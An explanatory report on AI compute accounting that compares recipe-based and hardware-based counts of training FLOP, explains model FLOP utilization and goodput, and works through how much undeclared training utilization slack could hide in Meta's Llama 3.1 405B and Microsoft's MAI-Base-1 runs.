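# Hardware utilization uncertainty in AI compute accounting

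## How useful computing is counted, and where the slack comes from

Compute accounting is the practice of checking an AI developer's description of its training runs against the computing its chips did. For each run, the developer declares the size of the model, the amount of training data, the method and the hardware. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or another state under a treaty, knows roughly how many chips the developer had and for how long. The two accounts should match, but they do so only loosely because AI chips (also called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) deliver only part of their advertised speed as useful training work, and that part can differ between two honest runs by a factor of three or more.

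Slack in the accounting matters because it could hide undeclared training. Suppose a developer declares an ordinary language model and reports a million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip available to the run for an hour, whatever it does in that time. The declared training may have needed all million, or it may have needed only 600,000, with the rest going to undeclared training such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that makes the model act autonomously over long tasks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two jobs, confirming that the declared uses of chips are what the developer claims and confirming that there are no large undeclared uses. One check they describe for the second job is whether the declared uses add up to the total computing the verifier expects. The less accurately the verifier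 knows how efficiently the chips ran, the less reliable this check is.

### Counting from the recipe

The unit on both sides is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The usual estimate of the computing in a training run is

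C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Using the total parameter count in the formula would overstate the computing by a factor of about 21.

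The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each active parameter multiplies one incoming number and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. For every layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters and, separately, how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that each of these two calculations takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations, bringing the total to about six. Updating the parameters adds very few operations per token,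 because developers combine the results of many tokens before each update.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same text and whose cost grows with the length of the text. How much this matters depends on the run:

- For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed one, a gap of about 6 percent.
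- Reflection puts attention at about 2 percent of Beam's pretraining, where the model compares tokens only within the same document.
- *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) has a worked count for an 8-billion-parameter model on texts of 8,192 tokens, and there attention comes to 22 percent of the total.

The recipe count is accurate to within a few percent for large models on texts of moderate length, and less accurate for small models on long texts. A verifier who knows the architecture can correct for this error, and it is not a major source of uncertainty.

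### Counting from the hardware

The second count starts from the chips:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × MFU × goodput

Peak FLOP/s is the highest rate the chip can reach in theory. It depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number. Erben and colleagues note that halving the bits typically doubles the rate.

MFU, model FLOP utilization, is the share of that peak that ends up as useful training work. Google researchers introduced it in their 2022 paper on the PaLM language model. The numerator includes only model FLOP, the operations that the training mathematics requires, each counted once. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives PaLM's full definition, which divides the observed tokens per second by P/(6N + 12LHQT), the tokens per second that the hardware would process at its peak rate P. N is the number of parameters,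 and the second term is attention, with L layers, H attention heads of size Q, and texts of T tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, each token requires 57.9 billion FLOP. Nvidia's GB200 chip has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so it would process about 43,000 tokens per second at 100 percent MFU. If it processes 21,600 tokens per second, its MFU is 50 percent.

Goodput is the time a run would ideally take divided by the time it took. Reflection measures it as the time spent on training steps that contribute to the final model, divided by the run's total duration. Crashes, restarts and losing work done since the last saved copy all lower it.

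Beam's published figures allow both counts. The count from the recipe is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The count from the hardware is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 6,144 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, running for 21.9 days at 18 percent MFU and 77 percent goodput. The two agree to within 9 percent, about as close as one could hope for with such heavily rounded inputs.

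That agreement depends on using the right MFU. Reflection also reports 21 percent for steady running, but that figure excludes the slow warm-up after each restart, and using it would put the hardware count 27 percent above the recipe count. If a developer instead averages MFU over the whole run, crashes included, the average already reflects the lost time, and goodput drops out of the formula. Beam's MFU on that basis would be about 14 percent. Multiplying it by goodput would count the same lost hours twice and make the hardware count too low.

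The chip count and running time are also harder to determine than they seem. The lost time in Beam's 77 percent goodput figure includes about 1.7 days, or about 250,000 chip-hours, when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Reflection also assigns only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to a main job and lets lower-priority work run on the other eight, so a verifier who counted installed chips would start with 12.5 percent more than the run had. Reflection disclosed all this, and none of it is suspicious. But none of those chip-hours went to the declared recipe, and a developer with something to hide would describe them the same way.

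### The two counts are not independent

Agreement between the counts does not necessarily confirm them, because chips do not measure MFU directly. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that MFU is a software-defined figure based on the model's architecture and its measured throughput. The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display is a different quantity, and it can stay high while MFU drops if the chip is waiting on its memory.

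A developer can calculate the MFU it reports by dividing 6ND, the recipe count, by chips × peak × seconds. A hardware count that uses this MFU will equal the recipe count exactly, whatever else the chips were doing, so the match tests only the developer's arithmetic. To learn more, the verifier needs independent knowledge of what MFU such a run should have reached.

When outsiders estimate utilization for themselves, the two counts differ. Epoch AI compared them for a few models and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues, who advise regulators to ask developers for both counts, put the limit at a factor of 2. This precision is respectable for a historical database of AI models but poor for catching undeclared training, since a factor of 1.7 would leave room for a second project 70 percent as large as the declared one.

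### Recomputation

Chips also do arithmetic that MFU doesn't count. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and for a large model these may not fit in memory. A common remedy is recomputation, which discards most of these results and repeats the forward calculation when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8.

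Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the number of operations the chips execute per second, including repeated ones, divided by their peak rate. With full recomputation, the ratio of HFU to MFU is therefore 8/6, or 4/3.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, measured at Nvidia how much time recomputation adds. On a single layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation added 39 percent to the running time. Based on the operation count alone, the increase would have been 33 percent, and the rest arose because the ordinary backward pass overlapped some communication with calculation. They then split the stored results more finely across chips and recomputed only the attention step, which uses a lot of memory but takes little computation to repeat. On a 530-billion-parameter model running on 2,240 Nvidia A100 chips,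 MFU rose from 42.1 to 54.2 percent.

Multiplying the old 42.1 percent by 4/3 gives an HFU of 56 percent, compared with about 55 percent for the improved version. The chips executed operations at practically the same rate before and after, but the improvement changed how many of those operations were repeats. A sensor that measured only how busy the chips were would have trouble distinguishing the two versions.

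A developer that reports full recomputation is telling the verifier that a quarter of all executed operations were repeats. This may well be true, since whether a run needs recomputation depends on the available memory and the length of the texts. The same developer can use it in one run and not in another. Reflection, for example, used none in Beam's pretraining but used full recomputation in Beam's reinforcement learning on long texts. If the claim is false, the developer could have used that quarter of the operations for other work.

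### Why chips fall short of peak

Even without repeated computation, no large run gets near 100 percent utilization. Data often can't move between a chip's memory and its processing units fast enough to keep the units busy. Chips that share a model must also wait while they exchange results over a network. When developers split the layers of a model into a pipeline across groups of chips, some groups idle until work reaches them. Splitting each matrix across many chips leaves smaller multiplications, which use the hardware less efficiently.

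Small engineering choices can greatly affect utilization. Reflection found that one routine, which only rescales numbers between layers, was occupying processing units that the communication software needed. Replacing it with another version cut the time per training step by 10 percent.

Some chips cannot reach their advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training software, reports that a single Nvidia L40S reached about three quarters of its advertised rate on one large matrix multiplication, the type of workload best suited to the chip. A consumer card, the 5060Ti, reached 108 percent, so advertised rates can be too low as well as too high. For the H100, widely used in recent training clusters, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites an achievable maximum of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, about 80 percent of the advertised 989 trillion, before any loss from connecting chips together.

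Utilization also depends on model size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of five Romanian language models, all trained on the same four H100s. Utilization was low for the smallest model (160 million parameters), higher for the middle sizes, and lower again at 6 billion. The totals reported for the whole campaign work out to about 45 percent of peak.

MFU also depends on which peak speed is used as the denominator. Nvidia advertises 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips in 16-bit formats, but that number assumes "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros in a fixed pattern. The peak for ordinary dense arithmetic, which *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses, is half as large. Dividing by the sparse peak instead of the dense one turns an MFU of 40 percent into 20 percent for the same training run. The same paper expresses the speed of 4-bit training as a share of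 the 16-bit peak, which is sensible for comparing throughput but gives little information about how fully the 4-bit hardware was occupied. A verifier can make almost no use of an MFU unless its peak and number format are stated.

### Where "20 to 60 percent" comes from

Erben and colleagues write that language model training typically reaches an MFU between 20 and 60 percent, and they cite Epoch AI's 2022 guide. The guide never states that range. It has a list of data points, some measured and some assumed:

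- 10 percent, an assumption for developers who don't optimise hard, and 25 percent for large projects that do try
- 25 percent for GPT-3 and 39 percent for Google's GShard
- 33 percent, OpenAI's assumption in an earlier analysis
- 43 to 52 percent, from a team that set out to maximise utilization
- 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA, and 62 percent for the Google software behind it

The guide recommends assuming 30 percent utilization for large language models. The list can fairly be summarized as 20 to 60 percent if the 10 percent figure is excluded. In its current documentation, Epoch AI gives a narrower range of 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs.

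The top of the utilization range has stayed about the same. The *Deep Ignorance* runs averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, which is 56 percent of the theoretical peak and 70 percent of the achievable peak. Korthikanti and colleagues reached 56.3 percent on a trillion-parameter model three years earlier. A reported utilization much above 60 percent in a 16-bit format is a reason to check how the developer counted operations.

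Some recent projects still report model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 20 percent or lower. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which continued the training of two small models on Turkish legal text, reports median MFU on H100s of 20.3 to 20.7 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, excluding time spent on saving and testing, and 18.7 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21 percent in pretraining on A100s. Beam's figure is lower than all of these, at 18 percent.

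MFU is even lower in later stages of training. EngGPT2's fell to 14 percent on longer texts, then to about 8 percent in a stage with more elaborate data handling, and stayed well below 10 percent in post-training, the final stage that shapes how a model behaves. Beam's midtraining, an intermediate stage that extended the length of text the model can handle, ran at 13.7 percent on texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent at 512,000. Part of that last drop is probably an artefact of Reflection's MFU calculation, which leaves out attention, because attention is no longer a small share of the computation at 512,000 tokens.

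Utilization of 20 percent is therefore ordinary for recent pretraining, not a minimum, so a verifier who rejected every run below it would accuse honest developers. Accepting anything between 20 and 60 percent would allow utilization to vary by a factor of three.

### The slack

How much undeclared work could that tolerance hide? Say a developer reports an MFU of u over H chip-hours but could have reached v on the same declared work. The declared work C is proportional to H × u. At efficiency v it needs only H × u/v hours, so H × (1 − u/v) hours are left over. If the developer spends those hours at efficiency v as well, the further work it can do is

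slack = C × (v/u − 1)

If a training run uses 100 chip-hours at a reported model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 20 percent, but 40 percent is attainable, the declared work could be done in 50 chip-hours. The other 50 could then be used for a second project of the same size, hidden behind a plausible training recipe.

| Reported MFU (u) | Attainable MFU (v) | Hours needed, out of 100 | Further work that fits, relative to declared |
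|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 100 | none |
| 20% | 25% | 80 | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 50 | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 33 | 200% |
| 50% | 60% | 83 | 20% |

Slack depends on the gap between reported and attainable efficiency, as the first and last rows show. A developer at 20 percent whose model and network allow nothing better has no slack. A developer at 50 percent who could reach 60 can hide extra work equal to a fifth of what it declared. The formula does not include the distance from u to 100 percent, because capacity above the attainable level could not have been used for anything. Time lost to failures affects slack in the same way if u and v are both averages over the whole run.

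EngGPT2's pretraining took about 235,000 chip-hours at an average MFU of 21 percent, with peaks of 31 percent. If the developers could have held 31 percent throughout, which is far from certain, the same pretraining would have needed 159,000 chip-hours. The remaining 76,000 are slack, equal to 48 percent of the hours needed. The model's entire declared post-training took only 4,000 chip-hours, so the slack would cover it nineteen times. Slack that looks tolerable relative to pretraining can therefore far exceed the computing needed for post-training, which may be the kind of training a verifier cares about most.

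The formula assumes that the hidden work runs as efficiently as the declared work could. If it runs at a different efficiency w, the slack becomes C × w × (1/u − 1/v). Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips inefficiently, so w may be small. With w at 10 percent, the 50 spare hours in the example fit hidden work equal to a quarter of the declared work instead of all of it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same 50 hours are still available. A verifier worried about a particular kind of training should ask how much of it fits into those hours, regardless of the FLOP total.

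The verifier has to supply the remaining term, v, which no datasheet lists and which changes as software improves. Before Korthikanti and colleagues wrote their software, 42.1 percent may have been close to the best MFU anyone could achieve with that 530-billion-parameter model on those chips. Afterwards, a developer still reporting 42.1 percent could have been hiding 29 percent more work without changing its recipe or hardware. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU for a given workload and cluster among the open research problems in verification. For now, a verifier has little evidence beyond what comparable runs have achieved.

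## Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where recipe and chip-hours are both public

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is the fullest published test of whether the two counts agree. Meta published the recipe, the speed per chip and the total chip-hours, so an outsider can check each against the others. The model is also dense, meaning that every parameter is active for every token, so there is no risk of confusing active parameters with total parameters. The case is now historical, since Meta trained the model on Nvidia's H100 and developers have moved on to faster chips and mixture-of-experts models.

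Meta's paper on the model family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the recipe as 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, on up to 16,384 H100s. It reports an MFU of 38 to 43 percent in BF16, a 16-bit number format, for three configurations:

| Chips | Tokens per text | Copies of the model | Texts per copy in each step | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
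| 8,192 | 8,192 | 64 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 128 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

Dividing each speed by its MFU gives a peak of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, so Meta evidently used the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion rather than its sparse peak. Meta also avoided recomputation when training on 8,192-token sequences, which made up most of the run.

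These speeds were typical for a large dense model on H100s. Nemotron-4 340B, a model of similar size, ran at about 405 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 6,144 chips, or 41 percent of peak, according to lecture slides by Narayanan.

### Why the same model runs at different speeds

One copy of the model occupies 128 chips in the first two configurations. Meta splits each layer's matrices across the eight chips of a server (tensor parallelism) and divides the layers among sixteen servers (pipeline parallelism). It runs many copies at once on different text (data parallelism) and combines their gradients at each step.

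Meta fixed the step at 16 million tokens, or 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens, for most of the run. Doubling the chips from 8,192 to 16,384 therefore doubled the copies and halved the texts that each copy received, from 32 to 16. With fewer texts passing through, the pipeline spends a larger share of each step filling up and draining. The paper gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

(P − 1) / (V × M)

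where P is the number of pipeline groups, M the number of batches that pass through in a step, and V the number of separate portions of the model that each group holds. Meta's engineers describe the set-up in more detail in a follow-up paper. According to Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, each portion was a single layer in text pretraining, which makes V about 8 for a model of 126 layers. If each text passes through as its own batch, the idle ratio is 15/256, or 5.9 percent, with 32 texts, and 15/128, or 11.7 percent, with 16. That alone would lower an MFU of 43 percent to 40.7 percent. Meta reports 41.

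So a verifier who knew the layout could have predicted most of this drop. But knowing the layout only helps predict the change from one configuration to another, and the 43 percent starting point still has to be measured.

When each text is 131,072 tokens long, a step of 16 million tokens contains only 128 texts. With 128 copies of the model, each would get one text, and the chips would be idle for almost twice as long as they worked. Meta instead split each text across 16 chips (context parallelism) and ran eight larger copies with 16 texts each. This keeps the pipeline as full as before, but the chips sharing a text must exchange data in every layer and wait during each exchange.

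Llama 3 compares tokens only within the same document, so a chip that receives one long document has more work than a chip that receives several short ones. Chu and colleagues note that the slowest chips often determine how long a training step takes, and that these chips are often processing a full-length text with no document break.

Throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes to higher midday temperatures changing the chips' voltage and clock speed. A verifier who timed the run only at night would slightly overestimate its average speed. For this run, a 1 percent error is about 300,000 chip-hours.

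### Matching the recipe to the chip-hours

Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, a public data sheet covering the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At a full speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the chips would perform 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in those hours.

The simple recipe count, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is 34.5 percent of that maximum. The detailed count by Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10^25, gives 37 percent. Utilization over the whole run was therefore about 35 to 37 percent, a little below the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reports for steady running.

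Lost time explains most of the difference. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90 percent of elapsed time (the goodput), despite frequent interruptions. Assuming 41 percent MFU and 90 percent goodput gives a hardware-based count of 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, within 1 percent of the detailed recipe count.

This match is somewhat lucky, because the detailed count depends on the length of the texts and on whether it includes unnecessary comparisons between tokens. By PaLM's formula, attention adds 8 percent to the operations the parameters need when texts are 8,192 tokens long, and 134 percent when they are 131,072 tokens long. But a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of the comparisons in the formula are unnecessary, and efficient software skips them.

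Meta used about 800 billion tokens, or 5 percent of the total, in the stage that trained the model on longer texts. The table below is calculated as if all these tokens came from texts 131,072 tokens long, and as if each chip ran at 400 trillion FLOP/s on all the shorter texts and 380 trillion on the long ones.

| Attention counted | Total FLOP | Share of peak over the whole run | Hours needed at Meta's reported speeds | Share of the 30.84 million hours |
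|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 × 10^25 | 34.5% | 26.4 million | 86% |
| Necessary half | 4.07 × 10^25 | 37.1% | 28.4 million | 92% |
| All, as in PaLM's formula | 4.35 × 10^25 | 39.6% | 30.4 million | 99% |

The middle row nearly matches Erben and colleagues' figure and is consistent with Meta's statement about effective training time. The bottom row implies that almost no time was lost to failures, but it can't be ruled out, because Meta ran part of the training on 8,192 chips at the higher speed of 430 trillion FLOP/s. If all the shorter texts had run at that speed, the last column would drop to 80, 86 and 92 percent, and the bottom row would be the one that fits. Both rows that include attention also overstate it somewhat, because Meta lengthened the texts in six stages and blocked attention between documents.

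The top row is the least likely. If Meta's figure of 380 trillion FLOP/s on the longest texts excluded attention computation, the chips would have been running at up to 64 percent of peak, which is implausible for the slowest of the three configurations. Beam's reported MFU, which excludes attention, fell sharply on long texts, whereas Llama's fell by only three percentage points.

The hours needed differ by 2 million between the two plausible rows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites PaLM's definition of MFU but gives no formula of its own. A regulator could determine which row is right by asking Meta for the one-line MFU calculation.

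### What else the missing hours may contain

Meta has published two figures even for lost time. In April 2024, while the largest model was still training, Meta (2024) announced an effective training time of more than 95 percent. The figure in the July paper is "higher than 90%". The two figures are compatible, since the first may cover other Llama 3 runs and an earlier period. But the difference between losing 5 and 10 percent of the hours is 1.5 million chip-hours, slightly more than the 1.46 million that the model card lists for training Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the family.

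The published MFU figures also don't cover the early part of the run, because they are all for steps of 16 million tokens. Meta started with steps of 4 million tokens to keep training stable, soon moved to 8 million, and reached 16 million only after 2.87 trillion tokens, 18 percent of the total. Smaller steps give each copy of the model fewer texts, and so more idle time, unless the developer also uses fewer chips. Meta increased the number of chips as the run went on, so the loss may have been slight. On 8,192 chips, a step of 8 million tokens gives each copy 16 texts, the same number it later had with the largest step on 16,384 chips.

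The model card also doesn't specify which hours are included. Meta defines the figure as the total GPU time required for training each model, which could mean pretraining alone or could include the post-training that turned the model into an assistant. In each of six post-training rounds, Meta had a model write typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the best. 6 × N × D doesn't include the compute used to generate those answers. The definition also leaves it unclear whether restarts, idle chips or abandoned attempts count.

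Some other work on Meta's chips clearly falls outside the declared recipe. Meta trained many small models, each with at most 10^22 FLOP, to choose the size of the large one. A hundred runs at that maximum would add less than 3 percent to the total. Meta also trained versions that could process images, video and speech, which it had not yet released when the paper came out.

### What an outsider could conclude

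From the recipe alone, an outsider could confidently estimate that the run needed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but could estimate the chip-hours much less precisely. The detailed FLOP count corresponds to about 57 million H100-hours at 20 percent MFU and 19 million at 60 percent. If Meta had reported 50 million, an outsider could not have shown from the recipe that the figure was wrong.

Meta's efficiency figures, an MFU of 38 to 43 percent and an effective training time of 90 to 95 percent, narrow the range to 28 to 33 million chip-hours. The reported 30.84 million falls in the middle. This agreement is much closer than usual. Across 23 models with both estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the recipe-based and hardware-based counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

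But 30.84 million chip-hours is still 2.9 million above the bottom of the range. An outsider who accepted everything Meta published could not rule out that those 2.9 million chip-hours went to other work. By the model card's figures, that is enough to train the 8B model almost twice.

One model's utilization can also be a poor guide to that of another model from the same developer. The card lists 7.0 million hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion one. With about 15 trillion tokens each, the simple recipe count gives a whole-run utilization of 25 percent for the first and 14 percent for the second, compared with 34.5 percent for the largest model. Counting attention on 8,192-token texts would raise each of these figures by about two points. Smaller models often use chips less efficiently, and the card may include other work in their totals, but Meta doesn't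 explain the difference. A verifier who applied the largest model's 34.5 percent to the smallest would expect about 590,000 hours, which is 870,000 fewer than the card lists.

All of this takes Meta's speed as given, but the slack depends on whether the chips could have run faster. An Nvidia benchmark provides some evidence that they could. It ran a model of the same design on up to 2,304 H100s at an MFU of about 54 percent, counting attention in full. Comparing tokens per second avoids differences in how MFU is defined. Each chip in the benchmark processed about 202 tokens per second, while Meta's 400 trillion FLOP/s corresponds to between 152 and 165, so Nvidia's chips were 23 to 33 percent faster.

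At Nvidia's speed and 90 percent effective training time, 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 23.8 million chip-hours. That is about 7 million fewer than Meta's total, a difference as large as the model card's figure for the entire 70B model.

Those 7 million hours should not be counted as slack, because Nvidia's test ran under easier conditions. It lasted 50 steps on synthetic data and took its speed from the last step, so it included no long-text stage and no lost time. More importantly, it gave each chip 3.5 times as many texts per step as Meta did. At that ratio, Meta's step of 2,048 texts would have allowed only about 4,700 chips, and training would have taken about 190 days even without failures. On 16,384 chips, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours amount to 78 days. Meta gave up some efficiency to finish sooner, as any developer in a hurry would. An MFU of 41 percent is unremarkable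 with 16,384 chips and a step of 16 million tokens, but it would need an explanation on 2,304 chips with as many texts per chip as in Nvidia's test. A verifier should therefore ask for the number of chips and the step size along with the MFU.

The number format matters even more. When Nvidia ran the same benchmark in FP8, an 8-bit format, the 2,304 chips processed 58 percent more tokens per second. MFU still fell from 54 to 43 percent, because the chips' peak speed is twice as high in FP8. A developer who declared BF16 but trained in FP8 could finish the declared work in 63 percent of the hours and have the other 37 percent for other work. Nothing suggests that Meta did this, but the recipe count would be the same for either format.

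Meta left out most of the figures that would allow an independent check. Erben and colleagues cite the paper's sections on infrastructure and training as an example of the documentation regulators should want, but note that they omit specific training timelines. Without dates, an outsider cannot multiply chips by days and compare the result with the model card's chip-hours. Knowing the size of the data centre would not allow the check either. The cluster had 24,576 chips, 50% more than the run ever used, and Meta had built two clusters of about that size. Over 78 days, the 8,192 spare chips in one cluster alone would supply another 15 million chip-hours, far more than any gap between the recipe and the card.

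## Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, an efficient organisation at 20 percent

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 41 percent of its chips' 16-bit peak. Microsoft AI, the division of Microsoft that builds its own models, trained MAI-Base-1 at about half that, despite using newer chips and making more than twenty optimizations. A verifier who had only Meta's run for comparison might suspect that half of Microsoft's chip-hours had been used for something else.

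Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, has enough detail to show why that doesn't follow. MAI-Base-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, then used reinforcement learning to turn it into the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1.

### Why sparse models use chips less fully

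Engineers call mixture-of-experts models sparse because each token uses only a few of the experts. In MAI-Base-1, every second layer has 512 experts and sends each token to eight of them. The chips have to hold all 512 in memory, so the model stores 28 parameters for every one that a token uses. The chips therefore do little arithmetic relative to the amount of data they store and communicate.

Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, explains why these models use chips less efficiently. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens must travel to their experts and back in every expert layer. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 37 billion active parameters out of 685 billion, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of training time without optimization. The experts' matrices are also small, which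 leaves parts of each chip idle. Matrix multiplication takes about 70 percent of the running time in Llama 3's 405B model but under 50 percent in DeepSeek-V3. Sorting tokens by expert adds about 9 percent to a layer's running time even in optimized software, and chips with experts that receive fewer tokens wait for the others. Finally, an ordinary processor (CPU) must launch each operation on the chip. When the operations are small and numerous, the chip may finish one before the CPU launches the next.

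Benchmarks give a rough idea of the total effect. Nvidia ran Qwen3-235B, a sparse model from Alibaba, on H100s in BF16 at 320 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 32 percent of peak. Its benchmark of the dense Llama design on the same type of chip reached about 54 percent, and different ways of counting attention explain only about two points of that gap. The same sparse model reached 30 percent of a much higher peak on GB200s, so the newer chips don't seem to be the problem.

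### Four versions on the same type of chip

Microsoft developed MAI-Base-1 through several versions, four of them on GB200s. For each new design, it first measured MFU with the software from the previous version and then removed the bottlenecks it found.

| Version | Active / total parameters | Experts per token | Chips | MFU at first | MFU after fixes | Efficiency gain over version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
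| 2 | 23B / 600B | 4 of 192 | 4,096 | 18% | 22% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 23B / 600B | 4 of 192 | 4,096 | 22% | 22% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 23B / 611B | 8 of 512 | 8,192 | 16% | 20% | 1.69 |
| 5 (final) | 35B / 1T | 8 of 512 | 8,192 | 18% | 20% | 1.69 |

The last column compares learning per FLOP. A gain of 1.69 means the version 2 design would need 69 percent more compute to reach the same quality.

Four fixes account for the whole improvement in version 2. Letting the network read the chips' memory directly allowed communication to overlap with calculation and made training 1.1 times as fast. A new attention routine sped it up by a further factor of 1.06. Dividing the gradients (the calculated corrections to the parameters) among the chips freed enough memory to skip some recomputation, which added a factor of 1.03. Rewriting a routine that prepared tokens for their experts, and had used only a tenth of the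 available memory bandwidth, added another factor of 1.03. Together, the fixes made training 1.24 times as fast and raised utilization from 18 percent to 22 percent.

Version 3 removed the limit on how many tokens an expert could receive. The chips no longer had to process padding, but they now had to exchange messages about how many tokens each would receive. Microsoft sent most of these messages while other work was running, and MFU stayed about the same.

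For version 4, Microsoft raised the number of experts from 192 to 512, doubled the number that each token used, and doubled the number of chips. To limit traffic, it compressed each token's data before sending it to the experts, but this made the experts' matrices smaller and the CPU's launch delays more important. MFU fell from 22 to about 16 percent. A faster attention routine then raised MFU by a factor of 1.14, and cutting CPU delays and grouping small operations together raised it by a further factor of about 1.10.

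The final version had 50 percent more active parameters, and memory ran short. Microsoft first split the parameters across more chips. The chips then had to collect them again for the backward pass and spent much of that time waiting for the network. Microsoft later moved some intermediate results into the CPU's memory, which made this split unnecessary and raised MFU from 18 to about 20 percent.

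One competent team's true MFU therefore ranged from 16 to 22 percent on a single type of chip. The fixes to version 4 sped up training without changing the recipe, so a developer who kept reporting the old speed would have 25 percent slack.

### Efficiency the team chose to give up

Microsoft required that two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce bit-for-bit identical models. Chips round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the fastest routines add them in whatever order they arrive. Microsoft fixed the order everywhere and switched off a feature of the chips' network that speeds up such sums. Microsoft AI acknowledges that this lowers MFU but doesn't say by how much in total. The loss may be substantial, because attention routines that add in a fixed order were among the main bottlenecks in version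 2, and better ones produced two of the largest speed-ups above. Exact reproducibility could help a verifier, who could in principle rerun part of the training and check that the results match exactly.

Microsoft also accepted lower MFU in return for better learning per FLOP. Between versions 2 and 4, MFU after fixes fell from 22 to 20 percent while the efficiency gain rose to 1.69. Together, these changes meant that each chip-hour produced about 54 percent more progress. Even at the 16 percent MFU it had before any fixes, version 4 would have made 23 percent more progress per chip-hour than version 2. Microsoft estimates the efficiency gain by training a series of smaller models, so these figures assume that it holds at full size.

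But the team didn't always choose the design with the most learning per FLOP. It compared its layout, in which expert layers alternate with ordinary ones, with a common alternative that has experts in every layer. The alternative's better variant had an efficiency gain of 1.03 when Microsoft counted FLOP, but only 0.82 when it counted time. That variant must have processed each FLOP at only about 80 percent of the speed of Microsoft's layout, and Microsoft rejected it. Similarly, using 1,024 experts instead of 512 would have improved learning per FLOP by about another 14 percent, but Microsoft stayed at 512 to balance quality against training and running costs.

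*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) studies this trade-off at Amazon. In its hardware count, MFU depends on the model's design. With a fixed budget of FLOP, the model predicted to be best was always the sparsest one allowed, in which each token leaves 98.5 percent of the parameters unused. With a fixed budget of four servers for five days, models more than 96 percent sparse ran too inefficiently to complete the planned FLOP, and the best choice was less sparse. MAI-Base-1 is 96.4 percent sparse, but Amazon's limit is for a much smaller cluster and may not apply to Microsoft's.

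In a larger search, Sarkar and colleagues found that the best model was not the one that got the most FLOP out of the hardware. A sensible developer may therefore never have aimed for the highest MFU that any model reaches on the same cluster. This complicates compute accounting, because the slack formula requires the efficiency that the developer could have reached on the declared work, and a verifier might be tempted to use that highest MFU instead.

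### The number-format problem

Microsoft's 20 percent figure depends on which peak throughput is used as the denominator. The run used FP8 for some of its arithmetic and BF16 for the rest, but Microsoft divided by the 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At 20 percent, each chip did 500 trillion useful operations per second, which is 25 percent more than Meta's H100s did at 41 percent MFU.

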